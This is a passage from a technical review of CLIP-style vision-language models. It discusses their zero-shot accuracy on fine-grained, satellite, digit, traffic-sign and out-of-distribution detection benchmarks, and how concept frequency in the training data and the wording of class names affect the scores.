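Another of their experiments keeps CLIP's image encoder but replaces the class names with a classifier fitted to a few labeled images. On the median dataset, the classifier needed about five images per class to match zero-shot CLIP. On Flowers102, one image per class was enough to beat it. The image encoder evidently distinguished many of the flowers, but the class names didn't identify them well. On Food-101 and Pets, zero-shot CLIP came within three points of a classifier trained on all the labeled images, so the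 names worked almost as well as examples.

When CLIP misidentifies a flower, it tends to confuse it with one of a few close alternatives. *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models* (Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt, 2026) turned Flowers102 into a multiple-choice test. The options for each image were the right name and the four wrong names that another CLIP-type model ranked as most plausible. Cutting the options from 102 to five raised CLIP's accuracy only from 75.2% to 78.3%.

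The study used the same format to compare chat-style models with the image encoders inside them. Molmo, a chat-style model, averaged 68.4% across ImageNet, Flowers102, Pets and Food-101. Its CLIP image encoder averaged 86.7% when paired with CLIP's text encoder. The 15 chat-style models in the study are now a few generations old, but the result is a reason not to judge an encoder by the answers of a chat model built on it.

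Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, tried to separate these causes with 1.01 million questions based on 13 fine-grained datasets. They asked chat-style models about the images and also tested directly whether the image features separated the classes. The models were better at recognizing visual features than at using them to identify the category. Yu and colleagues conclude that weak image features, weak links to words and missing knowledge all contribute, so vocabulary is only part of the explanation for these models.

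### Dog breeds and prior exposure

OpenAI also had five people classify all 3,669 test images in Pets. For each image, they chose one of the 37 breeds or "I don't know", without example pictures or internet searches. Their average accuracy was 53.7%, against 93.5% for zero-shot CLIP.

| Condition | Average accuracy | Accuracy when they gave an answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, no examples | 53.7% | 69.7% |
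| People, one example per breed | 75.7% | 78.5% |
| People, two examples per breed | 75.7% | 79.2% |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 93.5% | 93.5% |

The participants averaged 94% on STL-10's everyday objects, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. Seeing one photograph of each breed raised their accuracy by 22 points, almost entirely on images they had been unsure about. They could see many of the differences between breeds but didn't know which name went with which animal.

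CLIP had a large advantage in this comparison. To build its training set, OpenAI searched for captions containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 image-caption pairs for each. The queries included every word that appears at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and every entry in WordNet, the source of ImageNet's class names, so many dog breeds were search terms. The five participants had no comparable preparation, and a comparison with experts on dog breeds would have been fairer.

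CLIP's 93.5% on Pets is still an achievement, since it learned the breeds from ordinary captions and never trained on the Pets labels. Radford and colleagues use "zero-shot" to refer to unseen datasets, whereas the older usage refers to unseen categories, so the score doesn't show that CLIP can recognize a breed it has never encountered.

### Accuracy follows how often a concept appears

If these datasets test coverage, accuracy should be higher for concepts that appear more often in the pre-training data. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) checked this in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* for 4,029 concepts from 27 test datasets, including all six in the table above. Most of the concepts are class names, and the rest are nouns from captions and image-generation prompts.

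The team counted examples of each concept in public pre-training datasets. They reduced the words in captions to their basic forms and indexed which captions contained each word. They tagged the images using RAM++, a model that identifies the concepts an image shows. An image-caption pair counted only if the concept appeared in both. This requirement matters because in 5% to 36% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the caption and image had no concept in common.

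They then compared the counts with the accuracy of ten CLIP models trained on four of these datasets, which ranged from 3 million to 400 million pairs. Accuracy rose in a roughly straight line with the logarithm of frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(number of examples)

If b is 10 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a flower adds 10 points of accuracy, but the next 10 points require another 90,000 examples. The "exponential" in the title refers to this growth in the number of examples needed. The same pattern appeared when the models matched images with captions, and in 24 text-to-image models.

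Frequent concepts may simply have more training images that closely resemble the test images. To check this, the team removed the 50 million pairs most similar to the test sets from 200 million LAION pairs and analyzed a model trained on the rest. Its accuracy was much lower but still rose with concept frequency. The trend also held for models trained on 30 million artificially generated images and captions, which had a different mix of concepts.

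These controls make it unlikely that near-copies explain the whole trend, but they don't prove that frequency alone causes the differences, since rare things may also be harder to tell apart. The plots average accuracy over many concepts with similar frequencies, so they could be far off for a particular car or flower.

Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare relative to the size of the datasets. The same concepts tended to be rare across datasets, with correlations between concept frequencies ranging from 0.63 to 0.97. OpenAI's private data also comes from the web, so it probably has similar gaps.

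Udandarao and colleagues used the 290 rarest concepts to make "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 images with hand-checked labels. The concepts include eggnog, wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, though the gap seemed to shrink as models got larger. Part of the drop may come from visual similarity rather than rarity, since a wormsnake is hard to tell from other small brown snakes however many pictures a model has seen.

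In *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion with a different counting method. They had a language model list synonyms for each class, searched LAION's captions for them, and had another language model discard captions that used the word for something else, such as "tiger shark" for "tiger". Accuracy was again higher for more frequent classes on ImageNet and eight other datasets, including Flowers102 and Pets. CLIP scored below 10% on more than ten ImageNet classes, including night snake. OpenAI's CLIP and models trained on LAION showed similar imbalances, which supports the idea that they share the same gaps.

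Later studies extended this to images with more than one object. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) finds that the frequency of individual objects predicts how well CLIP handles combinations of them that were absent from its pre-training data. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) used artificial images of paired concepts to test a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. The model's accuracy correlated at 0.97 with how much more often the two concepts appeared together in captions than their separate frequencies would predict.

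### When the class name is the problem

A model can misclassify images it is able to distinguish visually if the class name is ambiguous. In Pets, for example, "boxer" could mean a dog or an athlete. OpenAI added "a type of pet" to the prompt template to resolve this, and found that similar additions helped on Food-101 and FGVC-Aircraft.

Flowers102 lacked class names, so somebody had to work them out, apparently lead author Alec Radford in CLIP's case, according to a footnote in the CLIP paper. A zero-shot score on Flowers102 therefore depends partly on the names the testers supply. Two groups that choose different common names for the same flower could get different scores from the same model.

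The aircraft names are unambiguous but obscure. Adding "a type of aircraft" to the prompt identifies "737-300" as an aircraft but doesn't help CLIP distinguish it from "737-400". A caption on a holiday photo is more likely to mention the airline or just "Boeing 737" than the exact variant. A model trained on such captions could learn to recognize the aircraft family without learning to distinguish its variants.

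Parashar and colleagues tested the effect of names directly. They replaced each class name with the synonym most common in LAION's captions, for example changing "cash machine" to "ATM", which appeared ten times as often. Across nine datasets, this worked better than OpenAI's hand-written prompts. The images and the model stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from the wording.

*Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports that CLIP relies mainly on the class name and makes little use of added details such as "fluffy tails" or "blue eyes". CLIP therefore mostly needs the name of a breed to find it in a set of photographs, while a person who had never heard of the breed could find it from such a description.

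### What specialist training changes

Biology is a good test of what broader training data can do, because many of its millions of species rarely appear in web captions. In *BioCLIP*, Stevens, Wu and colleagues (2023) further trained one of OpenAI's CLIP models on 10.4 million images of living things, covering about 454,000 groups of organisms. Most of the captions were built from the organisms' common names, scientific names and taxonomic classification.

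BioCLIP's extra training raised CLIP's average zero-shot accuracy across ten tests from 21.9% to 39.4%. Accuracy rose from 49.9% to 72.1% on Birds 525, a set of bird photographs, and from 10.2% to 40.7% on Danish fungi. The training improved the model's image features as well as its vocabulary. When both models were given five labeled images per class and no names, BioCLIP scored 68.8% and CLIP scored 51.5%.

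Stevens and colleagues also varied the names. They trained several versions of their model on a million images each and tested them on 400 threatened species left out of the training set.

| Names used in training | Tested with common names | Tested with scientific names |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 24.9% | 9.5% |
| Scientific | 11.0% | 22.3% |
| A mixture of types | 26.1% | 24.9% |

Using a different type of name at test time than in training cut accuracy by half or more, although the animals and plants in the pictures were the same. Training on a mixture of name types avoided the problem. Anyone who tests CLIP on species recognition should therefore report which type of name they used. CLIP generally does best with common names.

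The 400 species were new to BioCLIP's extra training, but the original CLIP's web training data may have included many of them. The original CLIP scored 31.8% on these species, the full BioCLIP scored 38.0%, and a version trained further on only 10,000 species scored 21.3%. Specialist training on too narrow a set of species can evidently make a model lose some of what it learned from the web.

*BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens et al., 2025) increased the training set to 214 million images and used a larger model. The table shows zero-shot accuracy on some of its tests.

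| Test | CLIP ViT-L/14 | SigLIP | BioCLIP | BioCLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds (birds) | 66.5% | 61.7% | 58.8% | 74.9% |
| PlantNet (plants) | 61.7% | 81.8% | 88.2% | 96.8% |
| Fungi | 7.6% | 36.9% | 40.9% | 83.8% |
| Insects | 9.0% | 27.3% | 34.9% | 55.3% |
| Plankton | 1.3% | 2.4% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| Average of ten tests | 25.5% | 39.5% | 37.6% | 55.6% |

The larger general CLIP model beat the first BioCLIP on birds, which are popular subjects for photographs, but on fungi it did little better than the 4% expected from random guessing. A single "species" score would hide this difference. A general model can also match a specialist on average, as SigLIP did, at least when the specialist is small.

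All four models did badly on plankton. One of them, a CLIP model, scored 1.3% using only the class names and 48.2% with five labeled images per class. Its image features therefore contained much of the information needed to separate the classes, but matching images to the names used almost none of it.

### Familiar words and tiny details

Fine-grained datasets usually show the object large and near the middle of the picture, so they are a poor test of whether a model can find a small detail in a crowded scene, even when the words for it are simple. Tomasini and colleagues made a test for this, called V\*-classification, from the 191 images of an earlier question-answering benchmark. The images average 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. For each image, the model has to choose the best match from one correct caption and one to three wrong ones that differ only in a small detail, such as whether distant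 statues are golden or white.

| Observer | Full image | Close-up of the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| People | 98.6% | 99.6% |
| Clipstral | 40.3% | 67.5% |
| All 14 models | 36.0–45.5% | 36.6–68.1% |

On the full images, every model scored within ten points of random guessing. With only 191 images, each score has a margin of error of about seven points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable. The gap between the models and people is far too large to be due to sampling error.

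Several text encoders also cut off the long captions, sometimes before the detail that mattered. The smaller Perception Encoder model processes only 32 tokens (words or parts of words), so its score of 36.6% on both versions is weak evidence of its visual ability. But Clipstral and the models based on chat-style systems process the full captions, and none of them scored above 45.5% on the full images.

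Most models did much better with the close-ups, so much of the difficulty lies in finding a small detail and keeping it in a vector that summarizes the whole scene. Knowing more category names wouldn't fix that, because a model could recognize nearly every car in Stanford Cars and still miss the color of one parked at the far end of a street.

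## Satellite images, digits and traffic signs

Several of CLIP's usual test sets contain images that people seldom post online with a caption stating the label. Someone who shares a satellite image will probably name the place, or the flood or fire it shows, but has little reason to add that the fields grow annual crops. Hardly anyone posts a single handwritten 7 with the caption "7". Both the look of the images and the task may be new to CLIP, so these datasets are more likely than sketches to fall outside its pre-training data. As with textures and flowers, though, a low score may mean either that CLIP's visual features are weak or that CLIP doesn't connect them with the class names.

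Comparing zero-shot scores with linear-probe scores helps separate these explanations. Radford and colleagues published both for CLIP ViT-L/14, and trained each probe on 2,000 to about 295,000 labeled images.

| Dataset | Task | Random guessing | Zero-shot | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 10 types of land | 10% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
| RESISC45 | 45 types of place seen from above | 2.2% | 71.6% | 94.1% |
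| MNIST | 10 handwritten digits | 10% | 87.2% | 99.2% |
| GTSRB | 43 German traffic signs | 2.3% | 50.3% | 92.5% |
| CLEVR | Number of objects, 8 options | 12.5% | 24.3% | 57.8% |
| KITTI | Distance to the nearest car, 4 options | 25% | 23.1% | 64.7% |
| PatchCamelyon | Tumor or no tumor | 50% | 58.8% | 85.8% |

On the first four datasets, CLIP's image vectors contain most of the information needed to classify the images, but matching them to class names loses much of it. EfficientNet classifiers trained only on ImageNet also reached about 97% on EuroSAT with a linear probe, so general visual features are enough to separate land types given labeled examples. CLIP's linear-probe result therefore doesn't prove that its training data included many satellite images.

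### Land seen from above

Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017) built *EuroSAT* from 27,000 patches of Sentinel-2A satellite images taken around cities in 34 European countries. Each patch is 64 by 64 pixels, or 640 meters across at 10 meters per pixel. The ten classes are annual crop, permanent crop (such as orchards and vineyards), pasture, herbaceous vegetation, forest, river, sea or lake, highway, residential buildings and industrial buildings. The labels come from the European Urban Atlas, a land-use map, and the team checked every patch by hand.

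The team chose classes that are visible at this resolution, but a house covers only about a pixel, so a model has to recognize a residential area from the pattern of the whole patch. The two crop classes look alike, as do the two building classes. The team didn't correct for the atmosphere, which leaves some patches with a strong color cast.

Sentinel-2A records 13 spectral bands, including several in the infrared, but CLIP accepts only red, green and blue. The missing ten bands aren't what limits its accuracy on EuroSAT. Helber and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on the color images alone, and it classified 98.57% of the test patches correctly.

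RESISC45 has 31,500 images from Google Earth, 700 for each of 45 classes. Its resolution ranges from 0.2 to 30 meters per pixel, and many images are sharp enough to show individual buildings. ViT-L/14 scores 12 points higher on RESISC45 than on EuroSAT, even though it has to choose among 45 classes instead of ten. Captions may explain this, since someone who posts an aerial photo of an airport or a church is likely to name it.

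Functional Map of the World (fMoW) contains satellite images from many countries and years, labeled by how the building or land is used. WILDS, the benchmark collection that also includes iWildCam, has a version of fMoW for studying shifts over time and between regions. New construction can change how a class looks, and a hospital in one region may not resemble a hospital in another. Researchers train classifiers on older images, test them on newer ones, and report both average accuracy and accuracy in the worst-performing region.

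EuroSAT and RESISC45 test whether CLIP can interpret overhead images at all, while the WILDS version of fMoW tests whether a classifier that can already interpret them still works in other regions and later years. As with iWildCam's split by camera, the split by year doesn't separate familiar from unfamiliar data for zero-shot CLIP. The comparison between regions is still useful, because a model that does much worse in Africa than in Europe has a practical problem, whatever its training data contained.

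### Why wording matters so much with ten classes

Each EuroSAT class has 2,000 to 3,000 images, or 7% to 11% of the dataset, so one badly chosen class name can lower accuracy by about ten points. Suppose CLIP recognizes 10% of 3,000 annual-crop patches under the dataset's own label, "AnnualCrop", and 90% under "annual crop land". The new name adds 2,400 correct predictions out of 27,000 images, which raises accuracy by 8.9 points even if nothing else changes. On ImageNet, one class accounts for only 0.1 points. The effect can also exceed the class's share of the dataset, because CLIP may assign images from other classes to a poorly chosen name.

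Another disadvantage of the label "AnnualCrop" is that CLIP's text encoder converts all text to lower case, and few people have ever typed "annualcrop" in a caption.

In *Beyond Templates*, Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues (2026) measured how wording affects the accuracy of 17 models on 12 satellite and aerial datasets. They described the same classes in seven ways: with one template ("a satellite image of a {class}"), with an average over several satellite templates, and with descriptions written by five language models. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy across the seven wordings for each of four general-purpose models.

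| Model | EuroSAT (10 classes) | RESISC45 (45 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 44.1–53.9% | 62.1–65.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 59.2–66.7% | 67.0–71.6% |
| MetaCLIP ViT-L/14, 2.5 billion pairs | 55.4–68.8% | 70.9–75.0% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 41.7–49.3% | 68.4–71.2% |

Changing the prompt wording shifted all four models' scores by 7 to 14 points on EuroSAT but by less than 5 on RESISC45. It can also change which model scores higher. On EuroSAT, CLIP ViT-L/14 beats the MetaCLIP model by 7.6 points with the single template but loses to it by 3.3 with descriptions written by the language model Mixtral.

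A prompt can raise the score even when it doesn't make sense. *IPO* (2024) searches for prompts written in ordinary English and tests them separately on two halves of EuroSAT's classes. On the first half, the class name alone scored 47.2%. The best prompt listed, an instruction to analyze the "vehicles" in the satellite image "with state-of-the-art algorithms", scored 65.0%, although none of EuroSAT's classes is a vehicle. Each half has only five classes, so each class accounts for about a fifth of the score, and a prompt can gain a lot by accidentally improving one class vector.

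Learning the prompt from examples has an even larger effect. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) applied CoOp to a small CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder, using 16 labeled images per class. Accuracy on EuroSAT rose by 60.3 points with no change to the image encoder, the biggest gain on any of the 11 datasets tested. The starting prompt, "A photo of a {class}", doesn't mention satellites, so a better hand-written template would probably have achieved some of this gain. Even so, names are a poor way to specify these classes to CLIP, since in OpenAI's tests a classifier fitted to one labeled image per class beat zero-shot CLIP on EuroSAT.

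Baltzi and colleagues found a partial remedy that needs no labels. They average the vectors of all the test images and subtract this mean from each one before comparing it with the class names. If z is an image vector, μ the mean and t_c the vector for class c, scaled to length 1, the model now chooses the class with the highest value of

(z − μ) · t_c = z · t_c − μ · t_c

The last term is the average similarity between class c and the whole dataset. Subtracting it corrects for class names that match overhead images in general. With descriptions from the language model LLaMA-3.1, this raised CLIP ViT-L/14's average over the 12 datasets from 63.7% to 68.5%. With ordinary templates, the gain was only 0.3 points. The method needs a batch of test images, and it could reduce accuracy if most of them belonged to one class, because it would then lower that class's score for matching its own images.

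Even mentioning satellites in the prompt doesn't help every model. *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Foundation Models without Annotations via Ground Remote Alignment* (2023) trained a satellite encoder, GRAFT, by matching satellite images with ground-level photographs taken at the same places. GRAFT does better with "a photo of a {label}", while CLIP does better when the prompt describes a satellite image. Giving both models the same template will therefore favor one of them, so a lead of a few points on EuroSAT means little unless the papers used the same class names and chose templates in the same way.

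### What training on satellite images changes

The review *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (2025) attributes the limited zero-shot accuracy of general models to the gap between web images and satellite or aerial ones. *RemoteCLIP* (2023) was an early attempt to close this gap by training CLIP further on overhead images. Its dataset contains 165,745 images from satellites, aircraft and drones, with five captions each. Most of the captions were generated by rules that converted the boxes annotators had drawn around objects into sentences stating which objects were in the image and how many there were. Images were also rotated by quarter turns during training, since an overhead view has no natural top.

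The RemoteCLIP paper reported that its model beat CLIP by up to 6.39 points on average over 12 datasets. Baltzi and colleagues got less favorable results on the same group of datasets. The table gives accuracy with several satellite templates. All the models are ViT-L/14 except SigLIP 2, which is the similar ViT-L/16.

| Model | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | AID | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 63.3% | 71.6% | 69.4% | 66.4% |
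| SigLIP 2 | 54.5% | 75.0% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| RemoteCLIP | 42.9% | 75.4% | 84.2% | 64.9% |
| GeoRSCLIP | 64.3% | 73.9% | 76.9% | 71.3% |
| SkyCLIP | 69.7% | 73.2% | 72.2% | 70.7% |

GeoRSCLIP and SkyCLIP, two models adapted to satellite images, do better on average than general models. RemoteCLIP, a third adapted model, does not, although Baltzi and colleagues write that adapted models consistently do better. On EuroSAT, it scores 20 points below plain CLIP. Its training captions describe objects such as planes, ships and cars, which are invisible at EuroSAT's 10 meters per pixel, so the extra training may have displaced some of what CLIP had learned about land. SkyCLIP's training captions came from OpenStreetMap tags, which cover many more kinds of place, and it scores six points above plain CLIP on EuroSAT.

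RemoteCLIP's best result in the table, on AID, is also its least trustworthy. AID is a set of 10,000 aerial images in 30 classes, and RemoteCLIP trained on some of them, as Hachnochi, Jaber and colleagues (2026) point out in *Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Multi-Retrieval*. RemoteCLIP's developers had searched for duplicates and removed up to 3,000 images per dataset, but they evidently did not remove all the overlap.

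Different papers also get different results for the same model. *Exploring the Potential of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training for Multi-Source Remote Sensing Data* (2026) reports 70.8% for RemoteCLIP ViT-L/14 on RS-C11, a set of 1,232 images in 11 classes. Baltzi and colleagues report 62.3% with several templates and 70.2% with descriptions from the language model Qwen-2.5, so prompt wording alone could explain the difference. The first paper is mainly about extending CLIP to radar images and to spectral bands it normally can't use, but its model also improves on CLIP in the standard zero-shot tests. With a ViT-B/16 encoder, accuracy on AID rises from 66.4% to 85.2%.

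Hachnochi and colleagues at Google trained a newer specialist, RS-SigLIP2MR, on more than 200 million examples, many with captions written by Gemini. They started from SigLIP 2 and raised its score from 72.4% to 80.4% on RESISC45 and from 41.3% to 50.6% on fMoW. Working from class names, the specialist still misclassifies about half of fMoW, so fMoW leaves more room to compare encoders than RESISC45 does.

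The Google team argues that classification is the wrong test anyway. An overhead image may contain both an airplane and a building, but a classification dataset accepts only one label. Analysts more often search an archive for every image that fits a description, such as "car parked on grass". The team built search tests of this kind, the largest with about a million images of the United States and 33 queries. The model ranks all the images for each query, and the score rewards it for placing matching images near the top. The usual measure is average precision. For a query with k matching images, it is

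AP = (1/k) · Σᵣ (number of matches in the top r) / r

where the sum runs over the ranks r at which a match appears. Hachnochi and colleagues divide by √r instead of r and rescale the result so that a perfect ranking still scores 1. If the only match is at rank 100, the usual formula gives 0.01 and theirs gives 0.1. Their scores therefore look higher than ordinary average precision and can't be compared with it.

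The search test reverses one of the classification results. RS-SigLIP2, an earlier specialist model from Google, beats SigLIP 2 by almost eight points on RESISC45, but on the million-image search it scores 42.1 against SigLIP 2's 50.7. RemoteCLIP scores only 28.2 on the search. Training to name whole scenes seems to have made these models worse at finding small things in a scene. RS-SigLIP2MR, which also trained on close-ups of individual objects, scores 68.7.

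The size of that lead is somewhat uncertain because the team designed the model and the tests together. Labeling a million images for 33 queries was impractical, so experts checked only images that at least one model had ranked in its top 30. A matching image outside every model's top 30 counts as wrong. But this doesn't explain why RS-SigLIP2 performed worse than the general model it was meant to improve on.

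### Handwritten and street-view digits

MNIST consists of small grayscale images of single handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. It is one of the easiest datasets in machine learning, and the best models trained on it classify 99.8% of the test images correctly. The best CLIP model gets 88.4% right, which is worse than the 92.5% achieved by logistic regression on the raw pixels, a simple method that learns how much each pixel counts for or against each digit.

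Radford and colleagues searched CLIP's pre-training data for both near-copies of MNIST images and images with similar content, and found almost nothing. They conclude that CLIP does little to fix the poor generalization of deep learning, and instead avoids the problem by training on so much data that most test images resemble something it has seen. They call it "a naive assumption" that this will cover everything.

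Logistic regression was trained on 60,000 MNIST digits and CLIP on none, so the comparison counts less against CLIP than it seems to. CLIP's 88% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so much of what it learned from other images carried over to handwriting. But people who can read printed numbers don't need thousands of examples to read neat handwritten ones, and CLIP had surely seen many printed numbers.

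Results also vary widely between CLIP models. ViT-B/16 scores 56.0% on MNIST and ViT-L/14 scores 87.2%, though they are less than seven points apart on ImageNet. MNIST has ten classes, so its results, like EuroSAT's, are sensitive to how the prompt is worded. OpenAI found that putting quotation marks around the number in the prompt improved accuracy on datasets that involve reading text or numbers.

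CLIP read only 51.0% of SVHN's street numbers correctly, well below any published result at the time. It had trouble with repeated digits and with blurry, low-resolution pictures. The test required the full number, so a model that read each digit correctly 71% of the time, independently of the others, would get only about half of all two-digit numbers right. The score therefore can't be compared with results on the version of SVHN that shows one digit at a time, which is used in work on merging models.

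CLIP does better with some other kinds of text.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Zero-shot CLIP | Linear probe on CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 88.4% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | House numbers in street photos | 51.0% | Not reported |
| IIIT5K | Single words cropped from photos | 90.0% | Not reported |
| Rendered SST2 | Typed sentences from film reviews | 67.9% | 80.5% |
| Hateful Memes | Typed text over pictures | 63.3 (ROC AUC) | 77.3 (ROC AUC) |

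The last two scores look low because the model has to classify the sentiment of the text as well as read it. Guessing would get 50% on Rendered SST2. The linear probe's 80.5% matches the score of a simple language model that received the words instead of a picture of them, so CLIP must have read much of the text. Radford and colleagues attribute this to the pre-training data, where digitally rendered text is common. The contrast with MNIST supports this explanation, but the comparison isn't controlled, since the tasks differ as well as the lettering.

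These scores are all from OpenAI's 2021 models and shouldn't be used to judge current encoders, some of which have trained on billions of image-text pairs. A higher MNIST score from a newer model wouldn't necessarily show better generalization, because its larger training set might contain handwritten digits. Calling MNIST out of distribution for that model would require repeating OpenAI's search on its training data.

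### Traffic signs

The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has 43 classes of sign. A linear probe on CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder scores 92.5%, compared with 76% to 81% for most of the EfficientNet models trained on ImageNet. CLIP's ability to read may help, since speed-limit signs differ mainly in the number. However, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is only 50.3%.

The missing class names are one likely reason. As with Flowers102, testers have to supply their own, and a sign can be named for its meaning ("no overtaking") or its appearance ("two cars in a red circle"). Captions may contain neither, because people who post street scenes have little reason to mention the signs in them.

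The amount of pre-training data matters too. OpenAI trained two small CLIP models on about 15 million pairs each, one using the photo collection YFCC100M and the other using its own web data. Both scored about 7% on GTSRB with class names, not far above guessing, but linear probes on them scored 66.8% and 72.5%. The models had learned features that distinguish many of the signs, but they could not yet match most signs to their names.

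### Counting, distance and tumors

CLEVR and KITTI are different because linear probes also do badly on them. With 2,000 labeled training images, a probe on ViT-L/14 counts CLEVR's objects correctly only 57.8% of the time. On KITTI, it scores 64.7%. Better class names can't help much if the image vector contains little of the information needed. Zero-shot scores on KITTI are also erratic. ViT-B/16 gets 44.0%, while the larger ViT-L/14 gets 23.1%, slightly below random guessing. With 711 test images, a gap that wide isn't sampling error, but it probably depends more on which of the four descriptions happens to suit road scenes than on how well either model judges distance.

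Radford and colleagues question whether zero-shot scores on PatchCamelyon are fair, since almost no human could spot the tumors without being taught. They suggest that a test with a few labeled examples may be more meaningful for such tasks. However, people with no special training can count objects, recognize traffic signs and tell a forest from a river in a satellite image, so CLIP's low scores on those tasks reflect real weaknesses.

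## Images of classes the model was not asked about

The tests described so far nearly always give CLIP a list that contains the right answer. In practice, the right answer is sometimes missing from the list, as when a plant-identification app receives a picture of a dog. OOD detection tests whether a model can flag such images instead of naming a plant. Researchers mix images of listed and unlisted classes and check how well the model separates the two groups, without requiring it to identify the unlisted objects.

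### Scoring the best match

The standard method for CLIP comes from Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. Their method, maximum concept matching (MCM), uses the highest softmax output as a score and flags any image that scores below a cut-off:

S = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

Here sᵢ is the similarity between the image and class i, and τ is a constant called the temperature. CLIP's usual scaling factor of 100 corresponds to τ = 0.01, which makes the highest output depend mostly on the gap between the best-matching class and the classes with the next-highest similarities. Ming and colleagues set τ to 1, so the score instead reflects how far the best-matching class's similarity exceeds the average for the whole list.

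Suppose the list has 100 classes. One image has a similarity of 0.30 with its best class and 0.20 with each of the others, so its score is 0.0110. A second image also has a similarity of 0.30 with its best class but 0.25 with each of the others, so its score is 0.0105. A cut-off of 0.0108 would accept the first image and flag the second, although their highest similarities are the same. The scores are small because the total is split among 100 classes, and only their order matters.

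Researchers usually report two measures, the false-positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95) and AUROC. To compute FPR95, they choose the cut-off that 95% of the listed images score above, then calculate the percentage of unlisted images that also score above it. If 400 out of 1,000 unlisted images do, FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the probability that a random listed image scores higher than a random unlisted one. For example, if three listed images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two unlisted ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the listed image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83%, compared with 50% for random scores.

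### ImageNet against plants, scenes and textures

The usual test uses ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the list and takes the unlisted images from iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures (also called DTD). The table shows how MCM performed with CLIP ViT-L/14. The last column comes from *In or Out?* by Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who looked through 400 random images from each of several popular test sets for objects on ImageNet's list.

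| Unlisted set | Content | FPR95 | AUROC | Images that do show a listed class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 plant species | 28.4% | 95.0% | 2.5% |
| SUN | Scenes | 29.0% | 94.1% | Not checked |
| Places | 50 kinds of scene | 35.4% | 92.0% | 59.5% |
| Textures | 47 kinds of texture | 59.9% | 84.9% | 25.6% |
| Average | | 38.2% | 91.5% | |

The same results look better as an average AUROC of 91.5% than as an FPR95 of 38.2%. The FPR95 means that a user who wanted to keep 95% of the images from listed classes would also let through more than a third of the images from unlisted classes.

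When Ming and colleagues used the highest similarity alone, without the softmax, average FPR95 with the smaller ViT-B/16 rose from 42.7% to 69.1%. MCM needs no training, and it beat several methods that do. However, a classifier fitted to ImageNet on top of ViT-L/14's image vectors did better than MCM, reaching an AUROC of 93.5% with a different score, called Energy.

The four sets can also be far too easy for some label lists. When the labels were the Stanford Cars classes, MCM's average FPR95 was 0.08%, which shows only that CLIP can distinguish cars from plants, scenes and textures.

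### Listed classes among the unlisted images

Some of the overlap that Bitterwolf and colleagues found is visible in the class names. Places includes hayfields and ImageNet includes hay, while DTD's "honeycombed" and "cobwebbed" correspond to ImageNet's honeycomb and spider web. Earlier researchers had removed four such classes from DTD, but about 20% of the remaining images still showed something from an ImageNet class, such as the zebras in many "striped" images.

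These images lower the score of a model that recognizes the objects in them. In one example, a Vision Transformer recognized a pole beside an empty desert road. "Pole" is an ImageNet class, so the model's high confidence was justified, but the test counted it as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 missed the pole and had low confidence, so the test counted the image as correctly flagged. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the images containing objects from ImageNet classes, the Vision Transformer's false-positive rate fell by more than half in some cases.

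More than half of the images in Places show a listed class, so a detector that recognized all of them would score badly, with an FPR95 above 50%. CLIP's FPR95 is only 35.4%, so it must have flagged many images that it should have accepted.

### Flagging the style instead of the class

A detector can also do well just because the images of unlisted classes look different. A close-up of a texture doesn't resemble a typical ImageNet photograph, whatever it shows. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) tested how much this matters for ordinary ImageNet classifiers. They compared new classes in ImageNet-style photographs with ImageNet-R's renditions of listed classes. When groups of images were matched by visual distance from ImageNet, recent detection methods reacted more strongly to the renditions than to the new classes. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich didn't change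 the classifier's answer, but it made two of the methods rate the image as much less familiar.

Whether this is a fault depends on the detector's purpose. Flagging a strange drawing may help someone who wants to catch likely mistakes, but someone looking for new species doesn't want a list of badly lit photographs of known ones. A test that pairs ImageNet with textures can't show which of these purposes a detector suits.

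To separate the two, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD, a test set of 31,807 images in 637 classes. They took the images from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. The recent methods did only slightly better on ImageNet-OOD than the simplest method, which uses a classifier's highest softmax output.

### Cleaner and harder tests

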